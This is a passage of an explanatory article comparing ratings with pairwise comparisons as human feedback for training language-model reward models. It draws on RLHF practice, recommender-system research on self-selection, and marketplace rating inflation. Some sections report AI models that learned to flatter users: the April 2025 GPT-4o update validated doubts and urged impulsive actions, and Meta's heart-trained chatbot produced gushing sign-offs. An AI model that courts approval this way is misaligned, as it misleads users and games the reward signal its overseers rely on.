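# Ratings or comparisons: what research on rating scales implies for collecting human feedback on AI

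## Ratings, comparisons and the training signal each one gives

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human feedback, meaning people's judgments of answers a model has written. The two basic forms of feedback are ratings and comparisons. A *rating* is a judgment of one item on its own, on a fixed scale, such as four points out of five. A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two items is better. Researchers also call ratings absolute or pointwise feedback, and comparisons pairwise feedback. Language-model developers mostly train on comparisons, while shops, film sites and surveys mostly ask for ratings.

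Much of the research on ratings comes from recommender systems, which are programs that predict which films, products or songs a person will like and use the predictions to choose what to show. One common design recommends what people with similar past ratings liked. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, give Amazon's five-point scale and the ten-point scale of the film database IMDb as examples of current practice. Researchers who study such scales, including in marketplaces and surveys, have found that standards drift upward, that people use the same scale differently, that new scores tend to move toward scores already on display, and that people with strong opinions are the most likely to respond.

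A recommender system mostly uses a person's ratings to predict that same person's taste, so a user who never rates a film above 3 still reveals which films she prefers. A language-model developer usually pools many people's judgments into one score, so it matters whether one person's 3 means the same as another's.

### How human judgments steer a language model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI took to apply it to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

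First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts (the texts that users type in), and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a *reward model* on the rankings. A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Third, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

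In the third step, the reward model, rather than people, scored the answers, because training needs far more judgments than anyone could pay for. A distortion in the second step therefore carries over into the third. If the scores in the second step depend partly on which contractor judged which answer, the reward model will learn some of the differences between contractors along with the quality of the answers, and the language model will train on both.

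### Graded comparisons, rankings and thumbs

A *graded comparison* is a comparison that also records how much better the preferred item is. It is easy to confuse with a rating because the person often clicks a number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a five-point scale where 1 means answer A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means answer B is much better. The number records how the two answers compare, and neither answer gets its own score.

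Other feedback formats can be converted into ratings or comparisons. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so InstructGPT's contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, produced 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Picking the best of four answers yields only three comparisons, because the other three answers aren't ranked against each other. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is a rating on a two-point scale.

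### The two training losses

To train a reward model, a developer needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the human judgments. Training changes the model in small steps to reduce the loss.

For ratings the standard loss is the squared error. If a person gave an answer the score s and the reward model gives it r, then

loss = (r − s)²

If a person rates a response 4, a reward model trained on squared error has a loss of 1 when it predicts 3 and a loss of 4 when it predicts 2. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models this way on five-point ratings of helpfulness and other qualities.

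A comparison offers no target number to aim at. The *Bradley–Terry model* fills the gap. It is a formula that turns the difference between two hidden scores into the probability that a person prefers one item:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With equal scores the probability is 50%. A lead of one point for A makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person actually made:

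loss = −log P(preferred over rejected)

The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

Graded comparisons need a small addition to the formula. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues coded the strength of each preference as m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". One variant subtracts m from the score difference inside the formula, so that a stronger preference requires a wider gap. Another multiplies the whole loss by m, which has the same effect as showing the model strong preferences more often.

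In all of these comparison losses the scores appear only as a difference. Add any constant c to the scores of both answers to a prompt, and it drops out:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Unlike ratings, comparisons do not fix the absolute level of a reward model's scores. A model that scores two answers 2 and 1 fits a comparison exactly as well as one that scores them 12 and 11. But if a person rated the answers 2 and 1, the first model would have a squared error of zero on each answer and the second a squared error of 100. Comparisons alone therefore give a reward model no basis for predicting whether the better of two answers is any good.

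Comparisons leave the overall level of the reward scores open, so developers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the finished reward model's scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The level can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators (people paid to judge answers) normally compare only answers to the same prompt. In practice one network scores all prompts, so the levels will not be wholly arbitrary, but the comparisons do not correct them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, and they tested comparisons across prompts. Such comparisons would fix the prompts' levels relative to one another, leaving a single arbitrary constant for the whole collection.

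### Offset, stretch and the case of Ana and Ben

A rating mixes the quality of the item with the habits of the person. A simple model separates them:

score = stretch × quality + offset + noise

The *offset* is how high a rater scores on average, and the *stretch* is how far apart the rater places good and bad items. Noise is whatever changes from one judgment to the next. Statisticians can estimate a rater's offset and stretch if raters have judged enough of the same items.

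Suppose that strict Ana and lenient Ben both read answers X and Y. These are the scores they would give:

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 |

Ana and Ben both think X is better than Y by the same amount. In the model, suppose X has a quality of 4 and Y a quality of 3, and both raters have a stretch of 1 and no noise. Ana's offset is then −1 and Ben's is +1.

If Ana rates only X and Ben rates only Y, the developer receives a 3 for X and a 4 for Y, so Y seems better. A reward model trained on these two ratings with squared error will learn the wrong order. If Ana and Ben each rate both answers, X averages 4 and Y averages 3. If they each compare the two answers, both choose X.

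The algebra is short. When one person rates both items, subtracting the second score from the first gives

difference = stretch × (quality of X − quality of Y) + difference in noise

and the offset is gone. It cancels whenever one person judges both items, whether that person makes a comparison or gives two ratings that the developer subtracts. A good part of the advantage that developers credit to comparisons is available to ratings too, if the developer assigns both answers to the same rater.

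Subtracting one rating from another works only if the rater's offset is the same for both and the scale is fine enough to show the difference. A comparison meets both conditions automatically. With ratings, the first is doubtful if Ana rates X on Monday and Y a month later. On the second, Wang and colleagues point out that an annotator can give two answers the same 3 for helpfulness and still prefer one of them.

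When different people rate different answers, the harm from the offset depends on how the developer assigns the answers. If the assignment is random, Ana's strictness affects good and bad answers alike, so it acts as extra noise that the developer can average out by paying for more ratings. If Ben rates most of the new model's answers and Ana rates most of the old model's, the offset will favor the new model however many ratings they give.

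Stretch does not cancel, so a rater with a stretch of 2 would put X and Y two points apart where Ana and Ben put them one point apart. A plain comparison doesn't show this difference because it records only which of the two is better. A graded comparison can bring back a similar problem, since some annotators may say "much better" more readily than others. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, found a similar difference between annotators from two companies. Judgments from Scale AI's annotators clustered around "better" in either direction, while judgments from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firm verdicts. But Translated's annotators judged the responses to multilingual prompts, which may have been easier and so produced responses closer in quality. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

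Neither ratings nor comparisons remove a bias that attaches to particular answers. If Ana dislikes long answers and X is long, she will rate X lower and be less likely to choose it over a shorter one. In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley–Terry model, each annotator perceives an answer's true value plus a personal bias that can vary with the answer, then picks the answer with the larger sum. Any bias common to both answers cancels, and they attribute the randomness in the model to the bias that remains.

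### How language-model training settled on comparisons

The mathematics is much older than its use in training AI. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in which the perceived value of each item varies around an average according to the normal distribution, and the item with the larger value when they are compared wins. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version given above, which uses the logistic curve. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic one to a better fit with data and easier mathematics. The Elo system for ranking chess players similarly uses the difference between two players' points to calculate the probability that one beats the other.

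Like chess players, chatbots in public arenas are matched against many opponents, as visitors compare answers from two anonymous models at a time. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. But each answer in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate a separate score for every answer. The method can still work because the reward model computes the score from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar answers.

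Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought human comparisons into modern machine learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, or marked the pair as equal or impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 judgments, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

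"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons mainly because people found it "much easier" to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. This was an observation from working on the tasks, not the result of an experiment on raters. The paper did test the two training signals, but with an error-free computer in place of the human. The computer supplied either comparisons or the true total reward of each clip, which the reward model learned using squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably, the paper suggests, because the size of the rewards varied so widely that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where rewards were reduced to little more than plus or minus, neither signal was consistently better. The test measured how easily a network learns from each signal, so it can't show whether people rate less consistently than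 they compare.

*Optimizing with comparisons*, an undated note on the website Arbital, argues that comparing outputs looks more promising than scoring them one by one early in training, when all of a system's outputs are bad. A rater with a five-point scale would presumably give nearly every output a 1, but could still pick the less bad of two.

Research on text summaries extended the method to language models, and InstructGPT made it the template for chatbots. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. The contractors also rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7 and marked whether they had faults such as invented facts, and OpenAI used these judgments in evaluating its models. Pairs of contractors from the training team agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

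Recent textbooks repeat both the human and the mathematical reasons for using comparisons. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents comparisons as a remedy for inconsistent reward values, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes their popularity to their simplicity and their fit with probability models of choice. The mathematical reason is solid, and the human one is plausible, but the early work that established the practice contains little measurement to support the human one.

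### What developers collect now

Open datasets from the past two years mostly contain graded comparisons. The largest recent human collections with a published method come from the chipmaker NVIDIA. For its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Wang and colleagues gathered 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not choose a tie, but they could choose "neither response is valid". The team kept the three judgments that agreed most, discarded pairs on which even those three disagreed widely, and averaged the rest. It published the pairs whose average rounded to zero but did not train the reward model on them.

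Smaller projects vary the design. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, used a five-point comparison scale with "about the same" in the middle. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) analyzes, has four judgments for each of 10,461 pairs, two from experts and two from crowd workers. Each judgment includes the strength of the preference.

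According to Kagrecha and colleagues, the major open projects ask annotators for fine-grained answers, then reduce them to two or three values (A better, B better and sometimes a tie) before training the reward model. Lambert likewise writes that developers pay annotators to report the strength of a preference but often train only on its direction.

Ratings survive beside comparisons, usually in a supporting role. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations with 21 language models, is an exception: participants placed every answer on a scale from 1 to 100. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) contrasts it with the newer Community Alignment dataset, whose participants only picked the best of four answers. The PRISM scores allow a researcher to form every possible pair and to estimate the margin in each. Elsewhere the two forms have separate jobs:

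- *PrivacyAlign* (2026) combines a comparison of two answers with a yes-or-no label on each one for whether it leaks private information.
- In OpenAI's CoVal project, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to a prompt. They then rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this).
- *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) replaces the human with a language model, which rates each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The researchers convert these scores into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

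In the last case one judge rates both answers, so a constant offset cancels just as it does for Ana.

Training can also use comparisons after the human feedback has been collected. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a reward model, trained partly on HelpSteer3, that compares every pair of answers the language model produces for a prompt. The system then combines the results into a reward for each answer.

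The leading commercial laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material but gives no format or quantity. It also states that conversations may be used for training when users send feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, in a passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The phrase suggests that workers compare responses but does not confirm it.

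OpenAI has used both forms. Its post *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company tests new models on small groups of users and looks at thumbs ratings and side-by-side comparisons. For the April 25, 2025 update of ChatGPT, the company also added thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Willison (2025) highlights OpenAI's belief that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The thumbs ratings were one of several changes, so the episode does not show that ratings caused the flattery.

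## Choosing who gives feedback: self-selection and J-shaped ratings

Anyone collecting feedback has to decide who judges which answers. Shops and film sites mostly let their customers choose what to rate and when. This leads to *self-selection*, a distortion that arises because the people who choose to respond differ from those who do not. It often produces a *J-shaped distribution* of ratings, with many top scores, some bottom scores and few in between.

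### The J shape on Amazon

For *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (2007), Hu, Pavlou and Zhang gathered Amazon customer reviews of three kinds of product between February and July 2005. Customers could give one to five stars.

| | Products | Reviews | Mean rating | Four or five stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 32,878 | 967,075 | 4.02 | 78% |
| DVDs | 17,978 | 2,034,552 | 4.19 | 73% |
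| Videos | 28,983 | 1,248,992 | 3.99 | 72% |

Hu and colleagues then looked at individual products with at least 20 reviews. For about 90% of them, a statistical test ruled out a single-peaked distribution of ratings. Even products that averaged around three stars had few three-star reviews. Many customers thought them excellent and others thought them poor.

The average of J-shaped ratings may still be accurate, since customers might really love or hate most products. To test this, the researchers gave a randomly chosen music CD, "Mr. A-Z", to 66 students and asked them all to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's. Sixty did, and the J shape disappeared. Only 3% of the students gave the CD five stars and 7% gave it one, compared with almost half and 17% of the reviewers on Amazon. The students' mean rating was 3.12, compared with 3.54 on Amazon.

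Hu and colleagues name two causes. *Purchasing bias* arises because people mostly buy what they expect to like, so those who would dislike a product rarely review it, and the average rating rises. *Under-reporting bias* arises because buyers with strong opinions are more likely to write a review than buyers with moderate ones, so there are few ratings in the middle of the scale. The students' answers support this second cause, because the more passionately they felt about their rating, the more willing they were to post it on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62).

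The experiment used one CD and a group of students. Unlike Amazon's reviewers, the students had not chosen the CD and were asked to rate it, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from each difference.

In 2017, the same three researchers found that shoppers notice both biases and try to correct for them by looking at the spread of the ratings as well as the average, but do not fully succeed.

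### How the shape forms

To see how under-reporting alone can affect ratings, suppose that 100 people buy a product and that those with extreme opinions respond far more often than those with moderate opinions.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who would give this rating | 4 | 10 | 36 | 30 | 20 | 3.52 |
| Share of them who respond | 60% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 60% | |
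| Expected published ratings | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 3.96 |

Half of the published ratings are five stars, although only a fifth of the buyers would give five. Three stars is the most common opinion among buyers but the least common published rating.

Buyers who would give one star and buyers who would give five are equally likely to respond, yet the mean rises by 0.44 because this product has more buyers at the top of the scale than at the bottom. For a product with the opposite pattern, the mean would fall from 2.48 to 2.04. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a mathematical model in which a buyer writes a review only if her satisfaction is below a lower cutoff or above an upper one. Without purchasing bias, the mean in this model is accurate only if the two cutoffs are equally far from the product's true quality, or if they are equal and everyone writes a review.

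Self-selection can also put two products in the wrong order. If 40 of 100 buyers would give a second product three stars and the other 60 would give it four, its true mean is 3.60, slightly higher than the first product's 3.52. With the same response rates, its published mean is 3.86, below the first product's 3.96. The product that nearly everyone finds fairly good now ranks below the one that divides opinion. In reward model training, this error is more serious than a general rise in scores, because the model would learn to score the wrong kind of answer higher.

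### How much the shape varies

Amazon is an extreme case. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) compared more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms by their *polarity*, the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale (one and five stars on a five-star scale). If people spread their ratings evenly over five stars, polarity would be 40%. More than two-thirds of the platforms, including Amazon and Airbnb, exceeded that. The beer site RateBeer, the film site MovieLens and Netflix (which has since replaced its stars with thumbs) stayed below 30%.

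Polarity was lower on platforms where the average reviewer writes many reviews, and the number of reviews per reviewer alone accounted for 39% of the variation in polarity between platforms. The same pattern appeared within Yelp, where infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 57% of the time and frequent reviewers of the same restaurants did so 36% of the time. Someone who reviews nearly every restaurant she visits will review the ordinary ones along with the best and worst.

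Schoenmueller and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effects of under-reporting and purchasing. They asked some students to rate the last restaurant they had visited, and others to rate a restaurant they had reviewed or would be most likely to review. Ratings in the first group peaked at four stars, while ratings in the second tended toward the extremes. Both groups had chosen the restaurants they ate at, so purchasing bias cannot explain the difference.

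Response rates can rise with satisfaction instead of following a U shape. *De-Biasing the Reporting Bias in Social Media Analytics* estimates that customers of the film-rental company Blockbuster had a 6% chance of posting a review when they were unsatisfied with a film, 23% when indifferent and 32% when satisfied. A correction that assumed unsatisfied customers were overrepresented would have made these ratings less accurate. Anyone correcting for self-selection therefore has to measure the response rates in their own data collection.

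### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Researchers who build recommender systems treat self-selection as a problem of missing data. Each user rates a small part of the catalogue, and the system has to predict the rest. Many prediction methods assume that ratings are *missing at random*, which roughly means that the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested the assumption with users of LaunchCast, a Yahoo internet radio service where listeners could rate songs from one to five stars. In 2006 they asked users how often they rated songs, depending on how much they liked them. The share who answered "very often" was 94% for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. About 65% said their opinion of a song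 affected whether they rated it.

The researchers then gave each participant ten songs to rate, drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer in this survey than among the ratings the same people had entered by choice. Some listeners had already rated a song in the survey, and their old and new ratings mostly agreed. So the listeners used the scale in much the same way both times, and the difference came from which songs they rated.

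Marlin and colleagues used the random ratings to estimate how likely an opinion was to end up in Yahoo's database. The probabilities for one to five stars were 1.4%, 1.1%, 2.7%, 6.3% and 22.5%, so a five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to be recorded as a one-star opinion. These probabilities rise toward five stars, whereas the listeners' own reports form a U. As with purchasing bias, the likely reason is that people seldom heard songs they hated, because LaunchCast played songs to suit each listener's taste.

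To measure the effect of the missing ratings, the researchers trained two prediction models on about 218,000 ratings that users chose to enter, then tested them on the random songs. The model that did not account for the missing ratings was off by 1.21 stars on average. The model that used the estimated response probabilities was off by 0.71, a reduction of more than 40%. Making the first model more complex improved its fit to the chosen ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for the random songs.

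The improvement depended on the random sample. When Marlin and colleagues let the model adjust the response probabilities during training, it performed much worse, because it tended to treat nearly all the missing ratings as two-star opinions. Volunteers' ratings contain little information about the people who stayed silent. But the sample did not have to be large. Ratings from 400 listeners who each received ten songs were enough to estimate the probabilities.

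### Paid annotators and feedback buttons

Paid annotators mostly avoid this bias. The developer assigns the answers and the annotator judges each one, so dull answers are rated along with excellent and terrible ones.

A developer can still bring the bias back by using the judgments to choose which pairs stay in the training data, as NVIDIA's team did when it discarded pairs on which its annotators disagreed. The choice of annotators also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue that expert annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users. The researchers therefore wanted to learn from users directly.

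Users of chat products choose whether to click the feedback buttons, and few do. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 software developers at Google who used the company's internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of the roughly 36,000 turns in their conversations, or 0.6%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude, warns that such data may overrepresent very good and very bad interactions. It therefore advises against comparing rates in the thumbs data with rates in general traffic, but considers trends over time informative. Those trends are reliable only if the same kinds of people keep clicking for the same reasons.

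Han and colleagues used an even rarer signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of responses get one. Hearts are most common in friendly chat with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, treating every response without one as a negative example.

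That treats silence as dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may do nothing, and that some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction. For instance, Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

The team then trained a language model on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of Love Reactions among users rose by 9.7%. With three times that weight, it rose by 28%, but the model's helpfulness score fell further. Too much weight also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In a shop, self-selection distorts a product's average rating without changing the product, but training changes the language model to increase its reward, so it can learn to write the kinds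 of answers that make people click.

### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

The best-known case of trouble with thumbs data is the April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

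OpenAI attributes part of the problem to the thumbs ratings it had added to the reward. It writes that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses and that this "likely" amplified the shift. It also suspects other changes, including those to memory and the use of fresher data.

OpenAI does not claim that the users who clicked were unrepresentative, and it reports no test of the same update without the thumbs signal. The idea that self-selection played a part is an inference, but a plausible one, because a compliment gives users more reason to click than a correct but dull answer does.

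Another explanation is that most people enjoy agreement in the moment, whether or not they rate responses. The tests before launch lend this some support. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI also admitted in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If this explanation is right, thumbs ratings from a random sample of users would also have rewarded flattery.

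### Why volunteers' comparisons have the same problem

Voters in public chatbot arenas are volunteers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how one of them, Chatbot Arena, works. Any visitor can write a prompt and vote that answer A is better, answer B is better, the two are tied or both are bad. The site picks the models and hides their names until after the vote, so a company's admirers cannot knowingly vote for its model. But people still choose whether to visit, what to ask and whether to vote.

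Comparisons cancel a rater's offset, but they don't cancel the effect of self-selection, because people who prefer one answer may vote at a different rate from people who prefer the other. Suppose that 60 of 100 users mildly prefer answer A and 40 strongly prefer answer B. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second vote, A loses by three votes to six, even though most users prefer it.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the lead of one answer over another is the logarithm of the ratio between the people who prefer each. With a fixed pair of answers, self-selection adds a second term:

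observed lead of A = log(60/40) + log(5%/15%) = 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.69

The second term is zero only if both groups vote at the same rate. Collecting more votes will not shrink it.

Volunteers on the French government's arena choose whether to take part, what to ask and whether to vote. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had gathered more than 600,000 prompts but only about 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors are unpaid and tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. They may ask short questions to test the models instead of bringing real tasks, and many avoid confidential or work-related prompts because the site may publish them. To keep participation easy, the site doesn't collect age, education or profession, so the team cannot adjust the votes to match the French population.

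Such differences between voters can change a ranking. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) analyzes comparisons by demographic group and reports that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for groups by political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnic groups. An arena with mostly young voters could therefore publish a noticeably different ranking from one with mostly older voters, even if every voter compared the answers carefully.

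### How to recognize self-selection

The lower the response rate, the less the ratings alone can show about users as a whole. Suppose that 70% of the users who respond give a thumbs-up. If 90% of users respond, then between 63% and 73% of all users would give one, depending on how the rest would have rated. If half respond, the range is 35% to 85%. At the 0.6% response rate that Nam and colleagues observed, it runs from almost zero to almost 100%.

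A J shape is a useful sign on a five-point scale, but a developer can't look for it in thumbs, which have no middle. Other checks work for any format:

- Compare people who respond often with people who respond rarely, on the same answers if possible. A large gap, like the one on Yelp, suggests that the occasional raters are picking out extreme cases.
- Compare response rates across topics and kinds of answer. Meta's hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, so a model trained on them learned little about the others.
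- Ask a random sample of users for feedback and compare their judgments with the volunteers'. This is the most direct check, and the sample can also serve to correct the rest of the data.

### Assigning, asking and weighting

The most reliable remedy is to assign annotators the items they judge, so that they can't skip the unremarkable ones. A developer can draw prompts at random from real use, with users' consent, and pay people to judge the answers. This works equally well for ratings and comparisons. Assigning items doesn't make the annotators representative of users, so the developer may also have to recruit from the groups that use the product.

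For judgments from the users themselves, the closest equivalent is random prompting, in which the software asks for feedback on randomly chosen conversations instead of waiting for a click. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that asking brings in people who would never have used a feedback button but annoys others, which introduces its own bias. In a field experiment by Schoenmueller and colleagues on the German service platform yourXpert, 90% of customers who rated before any reminder gave one or five stars. The share was 84% among those who responded after a reminder, and 80% among those who responded after a second reminder that offered five euros. Asking brought in more moderate opinions, but most ratings were still extreme. The developer should therefore record how many people ignore the request as well as what the others answer.

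A developer who already has volunteers' ratings can weight each one by the inverse of its response probability. In the example with 100 buyers, 5% of those with a three-star opinion respond, so each three-star rating counts 20 times. Each five-star rating, with a response rate of 60%, counts 1.67 times. The weighted mean is

(2.4/0.6 × 1 + 2.0/0.2 × 2 + 1.8/0.05 × 3 + 6.0/0.2 × 4 + 12.0/0.6 × 5) / 100 = 3.52

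which is the true mean of all buyers. The same method works for votes. Dividing A's three votes by 5% and B's six votes by 15% restores the original 60 to 40.

*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes two weaknesses of this method in recommender systems. The method depends heavily on accurate response probabilities, and it adds random variation. If the developer believes that 10% of the three-star buyers respond when the true figure is 5%, the corrected mean is 3.63. With the correct figure, each three-star rating counts 20 times, so chance has a large effect. The corrected mean is 3.62 with one such rating and 3.42 with three. Capping the largest weights reduces the variation but brings back some of the bias.

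A milder form of weighting, called *raking*, adjusts the weights of respondents until the weighted group matches the whole user population on known traits. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) applies it to voluntary customer surveys. Raking helps when one kind of user responds more than another. It cannot help when users respond only to their best and worst experiences, because the weights contain no information about the experiences they did not rate.

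Some companies look for signals that do not depend on a click. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of the developers' follow-up messages, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as with thumbs. About seven in eight of these signals were negative, perhaps because a user has to write again when an answer fails but has no need to say thanks when it works. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta tests new versions of its social chatbots by randomly assigning users to the old or the new version and measuring how much they use it over a week. This test includes users who never rate answers, but people may use a chatbot more for reasons other than the quality of its answers.

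The LaunchCast study suggests that the developer of a chat product with millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could keep the volunteers' feedback for its volume and pay for a small random sample to estimate who responds to what. Marlin and colleagues needed only five probabilities, one for each star rating. A chat product would probably need a larger random sample, because refusals and warm goodbyes draw clicks at very different rates and the developer would have to make separate estimates for different topics and kinds of answer.

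## Wording the scale: rating inflation and how to slow it

Ratings can crowd at the top of a scale even when nearly everyone responds. One cause is *rating inflation*, a rise in scores without a matching rise in satisfaction. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average ratings of sellers had risen in all five online marketplaces they studied. In the marketplace they examined most closely, they attributed much of the rise to inflation. Their 2020 working paper of the same title describes in detail how they separated inflation from real improvement.

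### Nine years of ratings in one labor market

The marketplace is a website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer scores the worker from 1 to 5 on six aspects, such as skills and communication, and the platform computes a weighted average. Over the platform's history, 81.8% of the employers who could leave feedback did so, so self-selection can skew the ratings much less than it can on Amazon.

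The average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect score grew from 33% to 85%, and ratings of three or below almost disappeared.

Rising scores alone don't prove inflation. The platform may have attracted better workers, matched them better to jobs or lost its worst ones. Filippas and colleagues could not measure every such change, so they looked for a second measure of employers' satisfaction that was less prone to inflation. If greater satisfaction explained the rising scores, both measures should have risen.

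The written comments provided one such measure. The researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the score from the text, then applied it to later reviews. Its predictions estimate what employers who wrote those words would have given under the early standards. In quarterly averages, the actual score rose from 3.96 to 4.86 by early 2016, but the predicted score reached only 4.25. The share of the rise due to inflation is therefore

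(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) = 0.61 / 0.90 ≈ 68%

This is probably an underestimate, since praise in words can inflate too. A simpler check, which needs no model, shows that employers who wrote the same short sentence gave higher scores in 2015 than in 2008, whether the sentence was praise or criticism. They gave work they called "terrible" an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The estimate has changed between versions of the research. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. The 2020 version put the figure at 67.7%, and the 2022 abstract attributes "much of the observed increase" to inflation without giving a percentage. In *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Filippas says the increase is "not because people are more satisfied". That goes further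 than the 2020 estimate, under which real improvement could explain up to a third of the rise.

### Why employers gave scores they did not believe

The platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the same worker again, and promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave a public score of three or less. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Employers almost never praised a worker privately after giving a low public score.

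In June 2014 the platform changed its private question, asking employers to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the worker. Over the next nine months the average private score fell, while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly.

Filippas and colleagues explain the gap by the cost of a bad public score. It lowers the worker's future pay, and the employer feels part of that loss, through guilt or through the worker's complaints. In their model, an employer who receives bad work gives a good score anyway if

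value of being honest ≤ share of the loss the employer feels × worker's loss

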